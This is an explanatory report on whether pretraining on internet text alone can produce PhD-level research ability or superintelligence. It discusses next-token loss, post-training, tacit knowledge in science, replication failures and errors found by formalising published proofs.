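# Can Pretraining on Internet Text Alone Produce PhD-Level Research Ability or Superintelligence?

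## The question, its terms and the argument for a plateau

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first and usually the largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Pretrained models can translate, write code and answer factual questions, although nobody trained them specifically for those tasks. Researchers disagree about whether predicting internet text could ever produce a system that does original research as a trained scientist does, or one that outdoes every scientist.

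That dispute often mixes up whether pretraining keeps improving models as it grows with whether pretraining is enough. Continued improvement would not show that it is enough, since a model could improve with every larger training run and still approach a limit below what research requires.

### What the training optimises

The model reads the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then nudges the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the quantity to be minimised as an average, which for a text of $N$ tokens comes to:

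$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t_i$ for the token in position $i$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives that token based on the tokens before it. Researchers compute the same average on text the model was not trained on and call it the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

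Suppose a document begins "Water boils" and the next three tokens are "at", "100" and "degrees", to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the model's loss on the three tokens. Since *e* to the power 0.77 is about 2.2, the model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If more training raises the probability of "100" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54.

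Suppose a page contains the false sentence "Water boils at 50 degrees". A model that gave "50" a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that token, and training on the page raises the probability of the wrong number because the loss formula has no term for truth. This hardly matters when most pages are right, but when most pages share an error, a model that reproduces the error has the lowest loss.

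Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that better source material does not fully fix this. A good textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, and they found such passages in a real pretraining corpus, including one on a common mistake in supply-and-demand reasoning. A model that has learned this pattern can predict text well while answering a question wrongly. On their account, a correct answer from such a model is a by-product of generating plausible text.

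None of this describes what happens inside the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. Similarly, predicting the next word of a physics argument may well require some reasoning about physics. So "it only predicts the next token" is a poor reason to expect a ceiling, and a serious argument for one has to be about the training text.

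The loss is also an average, so it may not show how a model handles the rare good answers that matter most in research. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured how closely each matched its data overall and how often it gave good answers far too little probability. The overall match kept improving during training, but these underestimates could become more common. Their frequency also predicted whether the best of many attempts would succeed better than the overall match did.

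### Base models and post-training

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained any further. Some developers end pretraining with a stage they call mid-training, which uses a smaller, cleaner, more specialised selection of text. The objective is still next-token prediction, so the result counts as a base model.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and the loss is computed only on the response. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check, such as running a test suite or comparing the result with a known answer.

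The difference complicates any test of pretraining. A base model given an exam question may continue with another exam question, because exam papers often list questions one after another. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't elicit it. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can already do, by prompting, sampling or light training.

### Three readings of "alone"

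The strictest reading of "pretraining alone", the prompting-only reading, allows any prompt but keeps the base model's weights frozen. The light-tuning reading also allows a little instruction tuning, on the grounds that this tuning teaches the model which of its abilities to use. The main-source reading requires only that pretraining supply most of the ability, and lets other training supply the rest.

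The light-tuning reading leans on what researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis: that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". A 2023 experiment gave the idea its appeal by turning a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the claim measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model:

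$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

If pretraining supplied nearly all of a model's ability, very short programs should be enough to draw it out. The tasks tested were school mathematics, translation and instruction-following, and did not include research. Short programs often worked, and on some tasks 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude.

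A thousand examples surely counts as light training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a supervised set of about 800,000 examples averaging over 5,000 tokens each. That comes to some 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Although the share is tiny, the set contains far more worked reasoning than any person could read, so calling it light would make the word meaningless.

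The main-source reading can fail on narrow tasks. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports on models given heavy post-training without pretraining. On one set of programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51% at the first attempt. A model of the same size with full pretraining and the same post-training solved 60%. A plain base model solved under 9%, even with lenient marking. Across the tests, the models without pretraining trailed their pretrained counterparts by 8 to 20%. With 0.1% of the pretraining, a smaller model closed half the gap. However, these models were tested on the kind of problem they had practised on in bulk, and nobody has a comparable stock of worked research projects.

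#### A base model sampled thousands of times

Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries. Over 3,000 tries the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. Has pretraining alone solved the problem?

Repeated sampling shows that base models can solve more problems than their first answers suggest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes a run in which reinforcement learning raised first-try success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell. But when only about three of 3,000 answers are right, something has to pick them out. Picking out a one-in-a-thousand answer takes about ten bits of information per problem, and on a benchmark that information comes from the answer key, not the pretraining text. Open research has no answer key. It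 seems fair to count a heavily sampled base model as "alone" only when the model itself chooses among its answers.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents a case that passes this test. Its procedure repeatedly picks a random point in a draft answer and has the base model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or discards the rewrite by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, favouring the more probable one. The procedure uses no further training and no checker. On competition mathematics it nearly matched a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and on a coding test it could do better. This is good evidence for the prompting-only reading on short problems with definite answers, but much weaker evidence that the most probable research plan is a good one.

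#### Web text written by AI

DeepSeek trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the model to a good deal of step-by-step reasoning.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. Some of this text is human writing edited by a model, so the share that contains machine reasoning must be smaller.

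The word "alone" is hard to apply to recent base models. Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, people post its output online, and the next base model learns from those posts. That base model has literally trained on internet text alone, but some of its skill may come from the automatic checker that graded the earlier model's answers. A corpus collected before 2022 gives a clean test of what human writing can teach. Results from later base models are weaker evidence, and nobody knows how much weaker.

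### Exams, research and superintelligence

"PhD-level" can describe the ability to answer expert exam questions or the ability to do research. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of very hard academic questions, states that a high score would show expert performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Exam takers are given questions that are known to have answers, while researchers have to pick a problem worth the time, notice when an approach is failing, and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. This report uses "PhD-level research ability" to mean those research skills.

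Superintelligence means ability well above the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work. Since that work includes research, a plateau below expert research ability would rule out superintelligence too. But text might be enough to produce a competent researcher and still not enough to produce one better than every human researcher.

The case for a plateau is weakest for exams, because huge numbers of textbooks, lecture notes and solved problems were written to teach what exams test. The case is stronger for research, because researchers leave so much of their work out of what they write.

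### Coverage, quality and quantity

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three things that text might lack, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. Coverage is whether the data show a skill at all, quality is how well they show it, and quantity is how much there is of the kind already in hand. The paper's example is a financial model in a spreadsheet. A corpus may hold thousands of finished ones but no record of anybody building one. Adding another thousand would raise quantity, and removing the badly made ones would raise quality, but neither would show how an analyst builds one.

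Forethought judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also notes that coding data are abundant, while data showing good research taste are much scarcer.

### The argument for a plateau

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most expert reasoning is never written down.
2. Much of what is written down is wrong or misleading.
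3. A text predictor cannot reliably exceed what its text supports.
4. More scale cannot make up for this, because text is finite and returns diminish.

So pretraining on internet text levels off below expert research ability.

Premise 1 is about coverage. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a web document as the compressed end product of a much longer train of thought, so the corpus contains the document but usually not the thoughts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, even people writing answers specifically to train a model tend to omit reflection and checking. Premise 2 is about quality. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is among those who have complained that a typical page of web training text is very poor.

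Premise 3 matters most to the argument, and its strength depends on what "supports" means. The premise looks too strong if text supports only what somebody has written in it, since a model can combine facts that no single author put together. If text supports everything that could be inferred from it, the premise is close to trivial, and the question becomes whether the surviving record is rich enough to infer expert thinking from. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, ends by taking the optimistic side. In Patel's view, a model that reached the irreducible loss, the floor set by whatever is truly unpredictable in text, would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labour. An opponent can reply that even a perfect predictor of today's web, asked for the solution to an open problem, would most likely write that nobody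 has found one.

Premise 4 rules out the reply that a larger training run will solve the problem. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, has called the data shortage "peak data". The sceptic in Patel's essay estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than seemed available.

Evidence from scaling bears mainly on premise 4. OpenAI reported that it could predict GPT-4's performance from training runs with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. Such a regular trend is some reason to expect further gains from larger models, even if the gains shrink. If larger models also start doing things their text does not demonstrate, that would count against premise 3 as well. A falling loss does not count against premises 1 and 2, because researchers measure it on held-out text from the same sources, with the same gaps and mistakes. For example,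 if chemists never wrote down a judgement, it is missing from both the training text and the test text.

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning directly challenge the conclusion that models will stay below expert research. Either method could take a model past expert level even if all four premises are true, because the premises concern only found text and both methods add something to it. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write out the missing thoughts behind web documents, the new material came from another model. In reinforcement learning, it comes from the checker. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* goes further and suggests that training on internet text may itself leave models stuck with a poor way of reasoning, though this remains a hypothesis for language models. Its analogy is AlphaZero, which learned entirely from self-play and surpassed AlphaGo,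 a Go program that had started from human games.

Defenders of pretraining can reply that if reinforcement learning only makes a base model's rare successes common, most of the ability comes from pretraining, and the light-tuning reading starts to look reasonable again. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments that both sides can be right, depending on the task. Reinforcement learning added new ability only where pretraining had covered a task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could already do.

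The word "alone" is hardest to apply when a model generates some of its own training text. Ruan and colleagues also had a model of about a billion parameters infer the reasoning left unstated in its training documents, train on the result, and repeat. The model improved over at least three rounds. Apart from a small amount of supervision at the start, it learned only from web text and its own guesses about the reasoning behind that text.

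## How much expert reasoning is ever written down

Expert reasoning goes unpublished for several reasons. Experts cannot put some of it into words, they could explain some of it but don't take the trouble, and they write some of it only in notebooks or emails that outsiders never see. Under Premise 1 of the plateau argument, all of this counts as missing, and a model trained on today's web does lack it. But the reason it is missing affects whether a model could infer it from the available text, and whether people could close the gap by writing more.

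The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, uses "tacit knowledge" for anything scientists can pass on in person but have not set out, or cannot set out, in words, formulae or diagrams. Collins lists five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: tricks of the trade that a scientist keeps back, or that a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realise that something needs saying, and the learner doesn't know to ask.
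- Ostensive knowledge: things a person has to see or feel.
- Unrecognised knowledge: habits that matter to the result although the expert has never noticed them.
- Uncognised knowledge: abilities like forming a grammatical sentence, which people have without knowing how they do it, and which some philosophers think nobody will ever be able to spell out.

Only the last kind, and perhaps some of the ostensive kind, is beyond words.

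### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve whose radius $r$ depends on the speed $v$ and the angle of imbalance $\alpha$:

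$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, adds that learning it would not help anyone stay upright. So people can use knowledge they are unable to state, and a true statement can be useless to anyone who lacks the skill.

Polanyi's (1962) examples in *Tacit Knowing* are closer to research. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't diagnose it until they have practised at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of work to classify new insects reliably. Polanyi also held that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for an inquiry, and that a scientist starts with only a vague sense that there is something to discover.

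Polanyi argued that people can still teach these skills because the teacher supplies examples and the pupil works out from them something the teacher could not have said. He cited an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon showed signs of expecting the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when asked.

Given this answer, Polanyi's account supports the plateau argument less than it first appears to. If a pupil can pick up unstated knowledge from examples, a neural network may be able to as well, since it also learns from examples without being given the rule. That depends on whether the text contains the examples. A radiologist's examples are images, so a text corpus mostly lacks them, but a writer's style is fully present in the writer's prose. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are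 close to “AI scientists”* (2026), describes pasting part of an unpublished 2012 essay into ChatGPT. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it couldn't point to anything specific that gave him away. This looks very much like unstated knowledge learned from text. The evidence is only anecdotal, though Lee mentions other journalists who got similar results.

### The tidied-up paper

Scientists could put a good deal of their thinking into words but don't. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), the Nobel laureate biologist Peter Medawar argued that it is, because papers misrepresent the thinking behind the research. He was not accusing anybody of false data or wrong interpretations. By convention, scientists present their results as if they had no idea what to expect, and ask what the results might mean only in the discussion section. Medawar argued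 that a scientist actually begins with a guess, and that this guess determines which experiments to run and which observations count as relevant.

Papers present evidence as leading to an idea when the idea came first. This could mislead a model trained on them, which would be worse than leaving the reasoning out. But Medawar was describing a convention, and his remedy was simply to put the discussion at the beginning. He also admitted to exaggerating and did not survey papers, so his talk is one experienced scientist's testimony.

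The geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, describes the same problem in more detail in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He observed that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in a few minutes, while explaining it to a room of specialists takes an hour. The written version runs to 15 or 20 pages and takes hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and respond to each other's confusion, whereas in a paper the author translates ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back. Thurston also recalled from his student days that many generally accepted results had no known written source, and anyone who doubted a result could ask around until somebody explained it.

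Thurston tried two ways of writing mathematics down. He wrote his early papers on foliations (a way of slicing a space into layers) in the conventional style, with occasional cryptic hints at the intuition behind them. Graduate students soon left the field, and by the time of the essay, Thurston thought few mathematicians understood it nearly as well as specialists once had. He partly blamed the papers, though people were also telling each other that he had left nothing to prove. For his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he mailed out notes in which he tried to convey how he thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

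Thurston's essay warrants some caution. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he wrote it to defend himself after two mathematicians, Jaffe and Quinn, had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics, and that people who quote the essay often forget this. Thurston also thought the gap between thought and document was especially wide in geometry, and he suspected it was much narrower in some algebraic fields.

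### Building a laser from the literature

Medawar exempted the methods section from his attack on the scientific paper, but evidence from laboratories suggests that it deserves criticism too.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the laser, and later at five in North America. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that copied the laser did so through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between laboratories.

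Secrecy was part of the explanation. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to prove the work was done, but never enough for others to repeat it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But secrecy can't explain all of it, because the builders did not fully understand the device either. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. In one case the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One team found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked, so the equations were a poor guide to what mattered.

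The study covers a dozen laboratories and one device. Many of the early articles were mainly meant to establish who was first, and laboratories that could arrange a visit had little reason to keep working from the literature. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the team that set out to follow it first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced design. Experiments could therefore replace the missing knowledge, but that is little help to a model that has only the text.

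### One measurement, step by step

Collins's 2001 study lets us check which parts of a single experiment were published. The experiment measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, which indicates how long a crystal keeps ringing once it starts vibrating. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

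To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and records how quickly the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes Q look lower than it is. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed to get a high Q. Checkhov came back in June 1999, and after another week they measured a Q above 100 million.

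| Step | What reached print | What personal contact added |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of crystal | Unclear; outsiders suspected special military crystals | An American-grown crystal gave a similar result |
| Length of the loop | A diagram with a very short loop, easy to take as a rough sketch | The loop really should be that short |
| Choice of thread | Unclear | Fine Chinese silk, after the Russians had tried other silks and got lower values |
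| Grease on the thread | A remark that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important | How much to use, and that wiping the thread behind one's ear can work |
| Clamping the thread | The principle | How many tiny adjustments it may take |
| Vacuum for trial runs | Probably nothing | A poorer vacuum will do, which halves the pumping time |
| Failed runs | Nothing, by convention | Keep making small changes for days before believing a low value |
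| Checking the sample | Nothing; the record was in Moscow notebooks | The crystal left in Glasgow was worse than Checkhov had first said |
| Final value | Yes | Confidence that it was real |

The printed column contains the result and an outline of the method. The other column contains most of the failed attempts, checks and advice. This supports premise 1 as it stands, at least for a delicate experiment.

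Nearly everything in the right-hand column could be written down, however. Collins sorted what the Glasgow team learned into his five kinds and found nothing of the fifth kind, because both groups already shared the same scientific background. They had acquired that background through years of training, so this does not show that a researcher can do without it. The amount of grease was the hardest thing to put into words, and one experimenter said there was "a feel for what's enough". Much of the rest was already on paper. For example, the Glasgow team recorded in its notebooks which colleague had greased each thread, since some people's skin worked better than others'.

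Collins suggested that authors report how long their first success took, how many runs they needed, and how many they still need, which would take only a few sentences. His own article has since put the trick with the ear into print, where a model can learn it. But knowing the trick would not have guaranteed success, since the Glasgow team had worked next to Checkhov for a week and still failed.

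### How large the scholarly record is

The published record is large. OpenAlex (2026), a free index of scholarship, lists 477 million works. That overstates the number of papers, because 192 million of them were recently added from data and document repositories. According to OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*, the index hosts the full text of 60 million open-access works.

Assuming 10,000 tokens each, about the length of a 15- to 20-page paper, the 60 million open works contain roughly 600 billion tokens, or 4% of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. If all 285 million of the older entries were full papers of that length, they would contain about 2.9 trillion tokens, or 19%, but many are shorter, are not papers, or are behind a paywall. The web contains far more text than any one training set. If it were ten times the size of DeepSeek's, the open papers would make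 up 0.4% of it.

These figures measure quantity, but premise 1 is about coverage. Tokens per hour of research give a better idea of how much is missing. If a 10,000-token paper reports one person's work for a year, or about 2,000 hours, it contains five tokens per hour of research. Two of DeepSeek's worked post-training examples are together about as long as the whole paper. Most of those 2,000 hours were probably not worth recording, but very little of the reasoning can fit in five tokens an hour.

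### Research in public view

Researchers also write outside their papers. They ask for help on forums, review each other's papers, keep open notebooks and give lectures that somebody transcribes. Programmers store the history of their code, including changes they later reversed. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) discusses MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics, and Polymath, a series of online collaborations to solve mathematical problems. Researchers have annotated such discussions to follow how an argument develops. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a 2010 MathOverflow post in which Thurston wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians".

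The web contains some records of research in progress. In a Polymath thread, for example, a reader can see an expert abandon an approach, and a model may not need many examples to learn what that looks like.

Lecture transcripts and forum threads cover some kinds of work much better than others. They can come close to capturing work that itself consists of text, such as programming and parts of mathematics. But a transcript loses the drawings and gestures that Thurston thought made talking so much more efficient than writing, and a forum post can't convey how a properly greased screw thread feels. People also tend to post once they have a question, so the scarcest material is about the weeks they spent deciding which question was worth asking.

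### Filling in what authors leave out

Authors leave out steps partly because they expect readers to supply them. When Thurston read papers in familiar fields, he looked for the thoughts "between the lines", and often felt it would be easier to write out the formal argument himself than to follow the author's. Students also learn to fill in missing steps, and a model that has read most of the mathematical literature might be able to do so on a large scale. Some training methods now have models reconstruct omitted reasoning.

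There is strong evidence that the published mathematical literature contains enough for a capable system to recover the logical steps it leaves out. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, so a human proof passes only after all its gaps are filled. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, reports that Anthropic's Claude completed a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of code. A human team had started the same project in 2024 with funding for several years, and Claude took a somewhat different route through the literature. This is evidence about the literature more than about pretraining, because such systems also go through extensive reinforcement learning and can check their work as they go.

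Logical steps are the easiest omissions to recover because readers can check the steps they fill in. Reconstructing an author's motives is harder. A reader can often guess from the choice of experiments which hypothesis Medawar's scientist began with, but the five ideas the scientist rejected beforehand may leave no trace. In one case from mathematics, the original guess survived only by luck. In the 1790s the teenage Gauss looked at tables of primes and saw roughly how they become rarer among larger numbers. He described this in a letter in 1849. Mathematicians proved the result in 1896, but the proof doesn't show how Gauss came to suspect it.

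Laboratory details are even harder to infer from text. A reader could not work out from the remark on pork fat how much to use, and could learn this only by trying it on a crystal. An Australian group independently reproduced the high sapphire values in 1999, using tungsten wire, but it had crystals to test.

### Hunches after training ends

Lee's essay accepts that training gives a model hunches, citing the authorship test as evidence, but argues that the model largely stops forming new ones when training ends. A scientist running experiments keeps noticing patterns, most of them too vague to state, and some grow into discoveries. A model with frozen weights has to rely on its context window, the text it can work with at one time, which Lee puts at about a million tokens for leading models. On a longer project, the model has to pass written notes from one session to the next.

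Lee compares this to an office that replaces an employee with a new temp every week. Each temp reads the previous one's notes, but even excellent notes won't include a suspicion that nobody could put into words. Lee believes that people make original insights from such half-formed thoughts, so he expects humans to keep doing the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

A reader of Understanding AI, the newsletter that published the essay, gave the best reply, which was that developers can periodically retrain the model on everything it has accumulated. Lee's objection still applies if they retrain it only on its notes, but they could include the raw results too. ChatGPT learned to recognise Lee's style from his articles without needing his notes on it, and a model might pick up an unstated pattern from thousands of experimental records in the same way. Whether this works well enough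 is an engineering question. Another reader pointed out that somebody would have to select what the model learns from and keep it from forgetting other things.

Lee's argument looks weakest in mathematics. By autumn 2026, according to He, AI had solved or helped to solve ten of 49 open problems that mathematicians had collected as a test, five of them without human help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, using methods from algebraic number theory that specialists on the problem did not usually use. In He's view, AI's intuition for what is true is becoming as good as the human intuition that Thurston described. So a model can produce original results without updating its weights along the way. But He also notes that AI has yet to come up with a major conjecture on its own that is both clear and hard enough to occupy mathematicians, and that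 is where one would expect intuition to matter most.

Mathematics may also be an unusually easy case, because a model can generate and check much of the evidence it needs. A chemist or a laser physicist depends on observations that nobody can derive from what is already known. For AI systems in such fields, retraining on raw results looks like the more promising answer to Lee. Those results would have to include failed runs, which are mostly in laboratories' own files, so the model would no longer be learning from internet text alone.

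## How reliable the written record is, and what filtering recovers

The text that experts do publish can also mislead a model. Premise 2 of the plateau argument is that much of what is written is wrong or misleading, but how much harm a mistake does depends on whether other authors make the same one.

Suppose 1,000 web pages give the melting point of a compound. If 600 have the right figure and the other 400 have unrelated typos in it, a model that matches the pages gives the right figure a probability of 0.6 and each wrong figure very little. Its most likely answer is correct because random errors mostly average out. Now suppose that 600 of the pages copied the same wrong figure from one handbook. The model gives that figure a probability of 0.6, and another thousand pages with the same mixture wouldn't change that, because the error is systematic. Irrelevant text, such as a page of stock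 prices, doesn't change the answer, though learning to predict it takes computing power and perhaps some of the model's capacity.

A high error rate therefore says little about a ceiling until we know which kind of error it is.

### Findings that do not replicate

The best measurements of error in expert writing come from psychology and the social sciences, where large teams have rerun published studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were half as large on average.

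Replication rates elsewhere vary a lot. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* cites a project in experimental economics in which 61% of 18 findings replicated. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) reports a rate of 28%. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025) reports 56% in the United States, where most of the original studies took place, and between 41% and 50% in France, Switzerland and India.

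The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The usual criterion for replication is a significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers met it. About 40% showed no effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the share of variation explained fell from about 6% to 1%.

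A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the second team may have changed something important or missed a real effect. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions. But some results also fail the easier test of repeating the original analysis. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers also tried this for 143 papers. They got at least approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same result for 54%.

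Much of this error is systematic, because journals prefer significant results. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.10, and many teams each test 100 people. At that sample size, a measured correlation must be about 0.20 or more to count as significant, and roughly one team in six will get such a result by chance. Those teams' correlations will average about 0.25. If only they publish, every paper overstates the effect, and reading more papers doesn't correct the error. The real studies varied in size, and other practices also inflate results, so the match with SCORE's medians is partly luck. But the preference is easy to see in a subsample of 200 papers, where Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of 3,066 claims were significant.

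In this example, five of every six teams publish no paper, so the written record is incomplete as well as inaccurate. A model can partly correct for this because replication reports are also on the web. It can learn from them to distrust small studies with surprising results, but not which untested findings are false.

### Errors in published proofs

The written record in mathematics is much more reliable. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, wrote a version for the proof assistant Lean in 24 days, and Axiom released it in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems this exposed were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and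 missing hypotheses. It also reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

The largest problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reached the theorem by a different route. A model that had learned the theorem from the literature would have learned a true result with a faulty proof.

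Such a famous proof probably gets more scrutiny than most. Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project, which appeared in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a news item by miho, reports that the collection contains 25,031 papers that AI had translated into Lean. The system flagged the main result as refuted in about 4% of them and flagged smaller discrepancies in about 75%.

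Nobody has confirmed most of these reports. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the AI translated the author's statement correctly, which Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* page says still needs human verification. Some of the flagged gaps are also easy to repair. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a certain quantity always reaches its minimum. The AI produced, as a counterexample, a curve that approaches zero without ever reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected result.

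*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which AI checked a few dozen published papers and flagged mistakes in five. A mathematician checked the AI's objections by hand and found that all five mistakes were real. Castillo-Ramirez adds that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so the corrections circulate only as folklore. Training on the papers therefore doesn't give a model the specialists' knowledge of which theorems to avoid.

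Mathematicians and economists can share a mistake for decades. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann whose proof rests on an assumption that he stated but never proved. Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times before Axiom's software flagged the gap. His colleagues at first assumed that Aumann knew about it. The theorem may well be true, but another fifty years of lecture notes would have repeated the gap in its proof.

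### Does poor text waste a model's capacity?

Replication rates describe expert writing, which is only a small part of the web. Karpathy criticised the rest in an interview with Patel, which Willison (2025) summarised in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reports Karpathy's argument that most internet tokens are garbage, such as stock tickers and slop, and that models memorise too much. Karpathy would prefer a small "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that reasons well without storing so much knowledge.

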